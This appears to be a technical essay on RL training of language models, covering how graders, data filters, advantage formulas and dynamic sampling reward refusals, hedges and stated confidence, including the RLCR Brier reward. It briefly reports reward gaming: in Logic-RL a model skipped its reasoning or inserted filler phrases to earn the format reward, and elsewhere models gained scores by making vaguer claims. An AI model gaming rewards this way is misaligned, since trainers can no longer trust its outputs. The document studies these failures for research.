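The team dropped the problems it could not repair. These checks focus on the question, so they could miss a wrong stored answer or a grading failure. Grading failures are a real possibility because the team estimated difficulty with a rule-based checker alone and added a language-model judge only for training.

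Repairing a question, like deleting it, leaves the training set with one fewer problem that a model should decline. A team could instead keep both versions and reward "I don't know" on the original.

### The filter's effect depends on the reward

Under a binary reward, discarding never-solved problems does not itself cause guessing. Suppose a model attempts the domino question eight times, giving a wrong number seven times and declining once. All eight attempts earn 0, so their advantages are also 0, and keeping the problem would have given the model no reason to decline.

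Now suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. The refusal then has the highest reward in the group. Its advantage is +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer, so the update makes declining more likely on this problem. Filtering out the problem prevents that update.

Problems that pass the filter can also favour declining, but less strongly. If one of the seven numbers had been right, the correct response would have received +2.33, the refusal +0.90 and the six errors −0.54 each. Declining still scores higher than a typical guess, but training pushes the model most strongly towards the correct answer. The filter therefore removes the problems on which declining is most clearly the right response for this model.

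How much this matters depends on the error penalty. With a penalty of 1, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of success is above one half, and most bands keep many problems below that. With a penalty of 0.1, guessing is better whenever the chance is above about 9%. A filter that requires one success in eight would then leave few problems on which the model gains by declining, so a team could add a reward for abstention and see little effect.

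Filtering can also remove the unanswerable problems that a team mixes in to teach the model to decline. If the team adds them before filtering with an ordinary grader, they all have a pass rate of zero and the filter discards them. Changing the grader to accept "I don't know" only partly helps. A model that declines such a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of never declining in eight attempts, so the filter would still delete about two thirds of these problems unless they bypass it.

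### What filtering gains

The strongest argument for filtering is that it saves computation. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original tasks, 20.7% of groups contained only failures. Replacing the tasks the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved reduced that share to 8.3%.

Training on very hard data can also make a model worse. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a model trained to find the object in an image that fits a person's intention. Training only on examples the model had failed lowered its precision from 61.7 to 60.8 after 500 steps, while training on a random sample of the data raised it to 64.5. This shows the harm of training only on failures, which is more extreme than leaving some in.

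*QUBRIC* (2026), which scores open-ended answers against written criteria, compared different pass-rate ranges for filtering examples. Keeping examples with pass rates of 10–30% gave a score of 69.9 on hard prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark, versus 71.2 for pass rates of 20–50%. But the 10–30% set had fewer than half as many examples (3,500 against 8,000), so difficulty may not explain the lower score.

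There is less evidence that removing never-solved problems makes the final model better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on three equally large sets, made up of the original tasks, the filtered tasks, and tasks audited to remove or repair faulty ones. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model improved by 1.4 percentage points with the original tasks, 0.9 with the filtered tasks and 3.9 with the audited tasks. Three runs each are too few to tell the first two gains apart, but auditing the tasks clearly helped more than filtering them.

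The filter removes the label errors that do the least harm. The 57 faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that affected an update. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up about a fifth of the groups that affected an update, with or without the filter. In one of these tasks, the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that the bug report didn't give. All eight responses added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the expected wording passed.

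The filter also discards problems from which the model could learn. In the audited set, the never-solved tasks had sound tests, and the model began to solve some of them during training, so they supplied 6.9% of the groups that affected an update. A larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer. The GLM-5 team uses 32 responses per problem, so a problem the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

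### Keeping some never-solved problems

A team that wants the model to decline problems it can't solve could keep some of the problems the filter would discard and reward the model for declining them. One way is to store "I don't know" as the correct response. This requires many more attempts per problem than an ordinary filter uses. *TruthRL*, for example, samples 256 responses before it labels a question as beyond the model's knowledge. With 8 attempts, a team would mislabel 17% of the problems that the model solves one time in five, and would reward the model for giving up on them.

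A fixed label also goes out of date as the model improves. Chakma and colleagues followed 156 problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. Over 120 training steps, the model's average pass rate on them rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run. Deng and colleagues account for this by filtering again with a later version of the model, and a team that labels problems for abstention would need to update its labels in the same way.

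The other way is to keep the stored answer and use a three-way reward. A correct answer still earns 1, so the model can stop declining a problem once it learns to solve it, without anyone relabelling the data.

Both methods make mislabelled problems more harmful. In one SWE-Gym task, 30 of 40 responses did what the bug report asked, but all 30 failed because the tests also required a feature the report never mentioned. Under a binary reward, such a task has almost no influence, since nearly every response earns 0. Under a three-way reward, the 30 good responses would each incur the error penalty and score lower than a refusal, so the model would learn to decline work it can do. A team that rewards abstention therefore has more reason than others to check discarded problems for mislabelling before reusing them.

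Existing recipes already include most of this sorting. If a stronger model reproduces the stored answer, as the GLM-5 team requires, the problem is very likely sound and its label is probably right, so it can stay as a hard problem. A check like the one in *P1-VL* can find questions with missing information, which can serve as unanswerable problems. A team can drop the rest, though this loses some sound problems that no available model can solve.

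Both of those recipes use binary rewards, so the hard problems they keep give the model practice but no reason to decline. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) likewise uses such problems for teaching. It built a curriculum, with help from a teacher model, around 147 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed in all 64 attempts, about 7% of the training set. The same problems could be used to teach a model the limits of its ability, but only if the grader can recognise a response that declines.

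## Extracting and grading the answer: how refusals and hedged answers are scored

Most graders use only the last line or two of a model's response, even when it runs to thousands of words. The reward for a refusal or a hedged answer depends on which text the grader extracts and what it accepts as a match.

### A typical mathematics grader

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* is a short grading program adapted from verl, the open-source training library behind *DAPO*. It works in four steps:

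1. Keep the last 300 characters of the response.
2. Find the answer. One setting takes the text after the last "Answer:", and the other takes the contents of the last box in the final 100 characters.
3. Compare that text with the stored answer. The "Answer:" setting first tidies both texts, for example by removing spaces, dollar signs and words such as "degrees". The box setting requires an exact match.
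4. Return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

For the blackboard problem, where the stored answer is 7, the box setting gives these results:

| How the response ends | Text extracted | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| boxed 7 | 7 | 1 |
| boxed 37 | 37 | 0 |
| "I don't know" in prose, no box | none | 0 |
| boxed "I don't know" | I don't know | 0 |
| cut off by the length limit before any box | none | 0 |
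| boxed 7, then boxed 37 | 37 | 0 |
| boxed 37, then boxed 7 | 7 | 1 |

The program finds no box in either the prose refusal or the cut-off response, so it can't distinguish a model that declined from one that reached the length limit. It does compare the boxed refusal with the stored answer, but the stored answer is a number, so the two don't match.

A boxed refusal would earn the reward if we stored "I don't know" as the answer to an unanswerable problem, as Song and colleagues do. But models often wrap words inside a box in a command that marks them as text. The "Answer:" setting strips that command before comparing answers and the box setting doesn't, so a refusal wrapped this way would still score 0 in the box setting.

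More careful graders check whether answers are mathematically equivalent instead of comparing their text. Math-Verify, a free checking tool, counts the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4} as equal to {1, 2, 3, 4} in an example from its manual, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Such graders can accept right answers in unusual notation, but a refusal still gets no credit because it isn't equivalent to any number.

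Looser extraction rules can accidentally score a refusal as an answer. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the response and gives 10 points if it is right. Suppose the erased number is 7, and a response says it might be 7 but then questions the working and ends with "I don't know". The rule would give this response all 10 points because 7 is the last number in it, but would give it none if the last number were 69.

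Multiple-choice graders have a similar problem. An example grader in NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a guide to writing graders, looks for a single letter after "Answer:". In "Answer: I don't know", that letter is I. The grader rejects it and returns 0 if the options are A to D, but would count the refusal as a choice of option I if they were A to J.

Responses that hit the length limit often score worse than any of these. *Tulu 3* gives −10 to a response that doesn't finish. *DAPO* also penalized such responses at first, but found that this punished sound reasoning for being long. Leaving them out of the update raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

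The final *DAPO* recipe instead adds a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and grows to 1 point at 20,480, where generation stops. A wrong answer or a refusal already earns −1, so a response that runs out of room without a correct answer earns −2. The penalty therefore encourages the model to stop early on a hopeless problem, but not to refuse rather than guess.

### Where declining earns less than a wrong answer

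A grader has to find the answer before it can check it, so many pipelines also reward correct formatting. Whether this puts refusals at a disadvantage depends on what the formatting rule requires.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a format reward for putting the reasoning between two tags. A refusal and a wrong answer both earn it if they follow tagged reasoning, so they still score the same. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) adds 0.1 if the response also puts its final answer between tags. "I don't know" earns the 0.1 only if it is between the answer tags.

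The grade-school math example in verl's manual page *Implment Reward Function for Dataset* requires the answer to follow four hash signs. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format and 0 for incorrect formatting. As in *VERIFY-RL*, a refusal in prose therefore scores 0.1 less than a correctly formatted wrong answer.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) penalized a missing answer more than a wrong one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie, and the model had to say which islander was which. The model gained 1 point for correct formatting and lost 1 for incorrect formatting. It then gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 if the answer was missing or the grader couldn't parse it.

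"I don't know" names no knights or knaves, so a grader looking for them would presumably find nothing to parse. The totals are then:

| Response under the *Logic-RL* rules | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, well formatted | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wrong, well formatted | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" between the answer tags | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| "I don't know" in plain prose | −1 | −2 | −3 |

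A guess with probability q of being right earns 3.5q − 0.5 on average. Even at q = 0, this is half a point more than a well-formatted refusal earns, whereas under a plain binary reward both would earn the same.

Xie and colleagues wrote the format rules to stop the model from collecting rewards without reasoning. Early in the project it skipped the thinking stage, guessed repeatedly or filled the space with phrases like "thinking process here", so they tightened the rules until these tricks no longer earned rewards. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so a refusal could only mean that the model had failed to find it. The model's average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, but Xie and colleagues don't report how often it declined before or after training, so the effect of the extra half point on refusals is unknown.

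In programming tasks, the grader runs the model's code against a set of tests, and only code that passes earns the reward. A response containing only the comment "I don't know how to do this" passes no tests, so it earns the same as a failed attempt. A comment warning that the code may fail on empty lists doesn't change the reward either, even if the warning is true and useful. Programming tasks usually have no equivalent of the answer box, where a model could put a refusal if a designer chose to reward it.

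Some tasks accept a form of declining as a correct answer. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label a statement True, False or Unknown based on given premises. "Unknown" earns the answer reward when the premises don't settle the question. But it is still a claim about the premises, so a model that chooses it because it failed to find an existing proof gets no credit.

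A grader can also check for false statements instead of looking for a match. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a response 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. A plain refusal contradicts nothing, so it should earn the same reward as a correct answer. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced false statements in short answers by 54.4%. In theory, the training is guaranteed to preserve the relative frequencies of error-free responses, so the model shouldn't drift from correct answers towards refusals. Scores that vary with the share of supported claims lack this guarantee, and models raised them by making fewer or vaguer claims.

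### What the prompt offers

A reward can reinforce only the responses a model produces, and the prompt strongly influences those. In the *DeepSeek-R1* template, the assistant thinks first and then gives the user the answer. A copy of the *DAPO* training set on Hugging Face has a similar instruction requiring the last line to be "Answer:" followed by the answer. Neither includes instructions for when the model has no answer. The DeepSeek team specified only the structure of the response in its template so that it could watch the model's behaviour develop without other influences.

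Suppose that, under such a prompt, a model declines once in a thousand responses. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training steps of 32 questions with 16 responses each, so there would be about one refusal every two steps, and only 1.6% of the groups of 16 would contain one. If the model declined 5% of the time, 56% of groups would. A designer who rewards refusals without changing the prompt may see no effect for a long time because the model produces so few of them.

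An instruction that permits "I don't know" may not be enough to get a model to decline, either. Song and colleagues' untrained models seldom declined even though every question included such an instruction, whereas the worked examples in *Abstain-R1* had a large effect.

### Hedged answers and lists

Doubt stated outside the boxed answer doesn't affect the reward. "Probably 7" and "certainly 7" get the same reward if the boxed answer is 7, so the reward doesn't train a model to match its wording to its chance of being right.

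A hedge can still change the score if it is in the text that the grader extracts. NVIDIA's "Answer:" setting extracts "probably 7" unchanged and scores it 0 because it doesn't match "7". But "probably n = 7" scores 1, because the program discards everything before the last equals sign. The last-number rule in *Tulu 3* extracts 60 from "7, about 60% sure" but 7 from "about 60% sure that it's 7". A model could learn from such cases to keep hedges off the answer line, but not when to doubt its answer.

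If graders accepted any list containing the right answer, a model could earn the point on the blackboard problem by listing every number from 1 to 69. Graders usually prevent this by accepting only one answer. The *Logic-RL* rules allow each tag to appear only once. An extraction prompt in evaluation software from Stanford's Hazy Research instructs a language model to take the last of several boxed expressions.

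A grader could instead divide the point, giving 1/k to a list of k answers that includes the right one. But a list would then never score higher on average than its most likely answer would alone. If 7 has a 60% chance of being right and 37 has a 20% chance, giving both scores 0.4 on average and giving only 7 scores 0.6, so the model would still do best to leave out 37.

Graders built on language models can process a whole sentence, so they could treat hedging differently, but their instructions often rule that out. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the standard grading prompt for SimpleQA. Its examples of correct answers include one that names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check. A hedged right answer therefore gets the same grade as a confident one.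 The prompt has a separate grade for questions the model did not attempt, which a training pipeline could use to give refusals their own reward.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler judge for several of its test sets. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and outputs only "YES" or "NO", so it again grades refusals and errors the same way.

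### Why a Brier term makes honest confidence pay

A designer can require the model to give a numerical confidence c between 0 and 1 with its answer, so that the grader doesn't have to interpret words like "probably". The reward then depends on both the answer and c. The difficulty is choosing a formula that gives the model the highest reward, on average, when it reports its true chance of being right.

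The Brier score does this with a squared error. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is the square of the difference between c and the outcome. Let q again be the chance that the answer is right. The average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model's reported confidence c affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals q, the model's chance of being right. Any other value of c raises the average penalty. If a model has a 60% chance of being right but reports 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.4 instead of 0.24.

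The Brier penalty would be a bad reward by itself. A model that honestly reports its probability q of being correct still has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which it can avoid by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

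Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), therefore keeps the ordinary point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from it. The average reward is then

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

An honest report earns q², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should give its best answer and state the true chance that it is right.

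| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at q = 0.1 | Average at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | 0.20 |

At q = 0.1, a guess presented as certain now averages −0.8, while the same guess with an honest 10% confidence averages 0.01. "I don't know" still earns at best 0, the same as an answer with zero confidence. Written as prose, it would also lose the format reward, because the prompt requires an answer and a confidence in tags. RLCR has the model guess and rate its guess, and leaves someone else to decide which answers to withhold. Because every response must contain an answer, requiring confidence reports might also repair models that have learned to decline everything.

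Other formulas that reward honest reporting can't always be combined safely with the correctness point. The logarithmic score penalizes a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty has no upper limit. If this score replaces the Brier term at equal weight, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has an average reward below zero, and the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0, which scores zero.

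Damani and colleagues compared the logarithmic and Brier scores in a game where a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and predicts the next. The prompt also let the model answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model didn't collapse this way with the logarithmic score, though it was slightly less accurate than with the Brier score (59.5% against 62.1%).

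### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, but left the stored answers unchanged.

Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, so 0 is perfect. The table also includes an alternative that requires more computation, in which a second model learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The other tasks are six test sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

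| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| correctness reward, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary training hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The ordinary model's calibration errors almost exactly match its error rates, which were 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. Nearly all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, and they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. So its calibration improved only where its accuracy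 did.

RLCR's improvement comes mostly from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a more mixed result. RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the second model also reached 0.10 and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On other subjects, RLCR's calibration error was 0.25, about half that of the ordinary model but still large. The improvement also depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

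One version was trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics training. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, partly because it often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number between the answer tags, a pattern apparently carried over from the mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

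Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a model trained with a reward of half a point for abstaining. That model had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, about ten times RLCR's. But it had never learned to state a confidence, and the test prompt didn't allow abstaining, so the comparison doesn't show which method handles difficult questions better.

### Confidence for users with different tolerances

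Wu and colleagues derive the same reward by considering when a model should abstain. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A cautious user might set t at 0.9, and someone looking for ideas might set it at 0.2. A suitable reward for each user is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. An answer with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when q is above t.

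In the first version, the prompt gave the threshold t and the model decided whether to answer, but it declined about as often at one threshold as at another. In the version that worked, the model always gives an answer and a confidence c, and the system withholds the answer from any user whose t is higher than c. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, the same values as in RLCR. RLCR's reward, including its Brier term, is therefore the average reward a model would receive if users' thresholds were spread evenly over that range.

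Training used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the *DAPO* problems, with a prompt requesting the model's "best guess", followed by a confidence on the last line. A third approach needed no stated confidence because, with a correctness reward, the estimate from PPO's second network can serve as the confidence.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The ranking column gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The last two columns give the number of right answers per wrong answer, first when the system shows every answer and then averaged over all thresholds. Both are calculated from the published accuracies and gains.

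| Model | Accuracy | Ranking | Right per wrong, all shown | Right per wrong, with withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO's second network | 39% | 0.88 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Wu and colleagues correctly emphasize that withholding answers helps their small model more than it helps GPT-5. The small model's ratio of right to wrong answers more than doubles, while GPT-5's improves by about a quarter. But GPT-5 starts so far ahead that it still makes fewer errors per right answer. It also had no special training for this test, only a prompt asking for its confidence.

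The ability only partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained with the Brier reward got 5.8% of answers right. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an error of 0.46 at that accuracy means its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. PPO's second network, which had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME (0.06), did worse on SimpleQA, at 0.67.

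Wu and colleagues also trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, so that readers could see which steps were doubtful. The grader still checked only the final answer, so the reward needed a single overall confidence. Multiplying the steps' confidences allowed the model to give a wrong answer a suitably low overall confidence without marking any step as doubtful. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. Using the lowest step confidence instead gave the model an incentive to mark its weakest step. This method also separated right steps from wrong ones better, with a ranking score of 0.79 compared with 0.74 for multiplication.

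All these methods train the model's confidence on the grader's verdict, so the model learns to predict whether its answer will match the stored one. If the grader often rejects correct answers in a certain notation, the model should report low confidence in them. If a problem lacks a premise but the stored answer relies on the usual assumption, the model should report high confidence whenever it makes that assumption too. In the HotpotQA experiment, low confidence could mean that the question was hard or that the paragraph with the answer was missing, and the reward didn't depend on whether the model identified the reason.

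## Turning rewards into updates when no sampled answer is right

After grading, the training algorithm has only a list of rewards for each problem. If a refusal and a wrong number earn the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for treating them differently.

### Advantages under a binary reward

Suppose that c of the G responses to a problem are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is c/G and the standard deviation is √(c(G − c))/G, so the group-relative advantages are

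- √((G − c)/c) for a correct response
- −√(c/(G − c)) for every other response.

If a model answers correctly once in a group of eight responses, declines twice and answers wrongly five times, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the model gives a sixth wrong answer instead of the correct one, all eight advantages are zero.

The update makes sampled refusals less likely when at least one sampled answer is right, and doesn't change their probability when none is. It never makes a refusal more likely, even on problems the model has no chance of solving.

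The cause is the tie in the grader, not the formula. Rewards of 1 and −1, as in *DAPO*, give exactly the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general version. For binary rewards, the update from one problem is

g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋),

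where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s̄₊ is the average direction of change that would make the correct responses more likely, and s̄₋ is the same average for all the others. In the group with one correct response, refusals make up two sevenths of s̄₋, and the update moves the model away from them in that proportion.

Other ways of calculating advantages give different numbers, but responses that decline to answer still get the same advantage as wrong ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation. The leave-one-out method compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other seven. For PPO, the table assumes that the second network estimates an expected reward of 0.1.

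| Method | Correct (1 of 8 right) | Declined or wrong (1 of 8 right) | Declined or wrong (none right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.88 | −0.13 | 0 |
| leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.14 | 0 |
| PPO, estimate of 0.1 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The exact values vary slightly between software implementations. For example, verl's code divides by the sample standard deviation, which changes GRPO's +2.65 and −0.38 to +2.47 and −0.35.

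PPO's learned baseline gives a signal even when every answer is wrong, but the signal is negative for both refusals and wrong answers. In practice, the network that estimates the baseline updates its estimate as the response unfolds, so individual words in a refusal and in a wrong answer can have different advantages. But when the model chooses between declining and guessing, guessing still has the higher expected reward. Refusals fell in Song and colleagues' experiments, which used PPO.

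Responses with equal advantages can still get different weights per token. The original GRPO gives each response the same total weight and divides it among the tokens. If a refusal has 500 tokens and a wrong answer has 5,000, each token of the refusal gets ten times the weight. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally because the original rule gave each token in a long response too little influence. Short refusals therefore lose less under *DAPO*'s rule, but they still gain nothing.

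### The same groups with a separate reward for declining

Now let a wrong answer earn −1 while an abstention still earns 0. The table compares the two schemes for three groups of eight.

| Group | Rewards (correct, declined, wrong) | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 declined, 6 wrong | 1, 0, 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 declined, 6 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 declined, 5 wrong | 1, 0, 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
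| 1 correct, 2 declined, 5 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 correct, 2 declined, 2 wrong | 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, 2 declined, 2 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Under the three-way reward, the group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size of eight. An abstention receives 0, so it has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, an abstention has a positive advantage when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones, although dividing by the standard deviation cancels much of the effect of λ's size.

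A single group is a noisy guide to whether the model should decline. Suppose the model's answers to a problem are right 60% of the time, and a group contains seven answers and one refusal. In 29% of such groups, the wrong answers outnumber the right ones and the refusal gets a positive advantage. Averaged over many groups, though, the refusal's advantage is about −0.27, so training still favours answering.

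### How often a group has no correct answer

Groups without a correct answer are common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school word problems. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 15%. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and more than 35% of the problems received no correct response.

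Larger groups help less than one might expect, because many problems are solved either nearly always or nearly never. Using solve rates from the Big-Math set, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have uniform rewards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, used the same group size on another mathematics set and recorded uniform rewards at 59% of training steps, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *EP-GRPO* doesn't separate all-right from all-wrong groups, and *DAPO* found that all-right groups become more common during training, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed more often.

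### Dynamic sampling

With dynamic sampling, *DAPO* replaces groups with uniform rewards by drawing more problems until the batch is full. The condition for keeping a group is

0 < number of responses equivalent to the stored answer < G.

With the paper's settings, each batch contains 512 problems with 16 responses each, between 1 and 15 of them correct. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on the AIME competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. The benefit may be smaller, since the model scored 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it in the reproduction runs listed in verl's *Recipe* (2025).

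Under a binary reward, every group that survives this filter contains a correct answer, so every refusal in the batch has a negative advantage. Without the filter, some refusals would be in all-wrong groups and have an advantage of zero, but dynamic sampling replaces those groups with ones where any refusal has a negative advantage.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, calculate how much this changes the average penalty. On a problem the model solves one time in ten, with groups of eight, the average negative advantage of a response that isn't correct grows by a factor of 1.92, while the average positive advantage of a correct response barely changes. They conclude that dynamic sampling teaches the model more to avoid errors than to repeat rare successes.

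That conclusion seems too strong. The advantages in every group sum to zero, so the total push towards correct answers always equals the total push away from all other answers. Dynamic sampling increases both totals equally by putting more mixed groups into the batch. Gan and colleagues' remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half the answers in a group are correct, still raised average accuracy by about 5 points over the best alternative. But they compared the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate all the scores. Their method keeps *DAPO*'s filter and gives refusals no credit.

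### A filter that undoes the repair

*DAPO*'s condition counts correct answers. For binary rewards, this is the same as checking whether the rewards differ, which is how Bay and Yearick describe the filter. With a three-way reward, the two rules can give different results, because rewards can differ even when no answer is correct.

In the earlier group with two refusals and six wrong answers, under rewards of 1, 0 and −1, each refusal should get +1.73, the strongest push towards declining in any of the groups above. But a filter based on the number of correct answers discards this group before the update because it has none. A filter based on the variance of the rewards would keep it.

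The loss can be large. Suppose that on a hard problem the model is right 5% of the time, declines 15% of the time and is wrong 80% of the time. With groups of eight:

- 34% of groups contain both a correct answer and some other response, so both filters keep them
- 50% contain refusals and wrong answers but nothing correct, so only the variance filter keeps them
- 17% contain only wrong answers, and both filters discard them.

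The count filter would therefore remove about 60% of the groups from which the model could learn on this problem, and all of the removed groups would have reinforced refusals. Some reinforcement of refusals would remain, because mixed groups also reinforce them when errors outnumber successes. A designer who saw a weak effect might blame the size of the penalty, when the filter had removed most of the groups that teach the model to decline. Keeping the groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals carries the opposite risk, because they could dominate the early updates and teach the model to decline too much.

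Song and colleagues' fix avoids this problem. The stored answer to their unanswerable problems is "I don't know", so a refusal would count as correct, and *DAPO*'s filter would keep any group that contains both refusals and other responses.

### What common training libraries do

Training libraries implement dynamic sampling in different ways, and some of the differences are easy to miss.

verl discards groups in which a chosen metric is the same for every response. The example configuration sets this metric to accuracy, which reproduces *DAPO*'s rule. A designer can change it to a score or to the total reward.

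NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. This suits a three-way reward, but the same example configuration includes a rescaling step that can remove the difference between a wrong answer and an abstention. The step first limits every reward to between 0 and 1, then stretches that range to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer worth −1 becomes 0, the same as an abstention, and both end up at −1. To prevent this, the designer needs to lower the bottom of the input range to −1.

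OpenRLHF, another open-source library, lets the grading function return two values. According to its *RL Training Guide*, one sets the advantages and the other, called the score, decides which responses the filter keeps. The guide's example returns the same number for both and keeps scores between 0 and 1. If a designer used a three-way reward for both values and the filter averaged the scores, the group with one correct answer, two refusals and five errors would average −0.5 and fall outside that range. Returning scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would avoid this while leaving the rewards at 1, 0 and −1.

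The swift library skips groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* (Zeng, 2025) describes AReaL's filter as excluding groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists dynamic sampling as unsupported in its TRL library, so groups with identical rewards stay in the batch.

| Library | What the filter uses | Effect on a group with 2 declined and 6 wrong, under rewards 1, 0, −1 |
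|---|---|---|
| verl, example settings | accuracy | discards it |
| verl, metric changed to the reward | reward | keeps it |
| NVIDIA, NeMo RL | standard deviation of the reward | keeps it, unless rescaling restores the tie |
| swift | standard deviation of the reward | keeps it |
| OpenRLHF | a separate score within a range | depends on the score |
| Zeng, AReaL | whether responses are all correct or all incorrect | discards it, if a refusal counts as incorrect |
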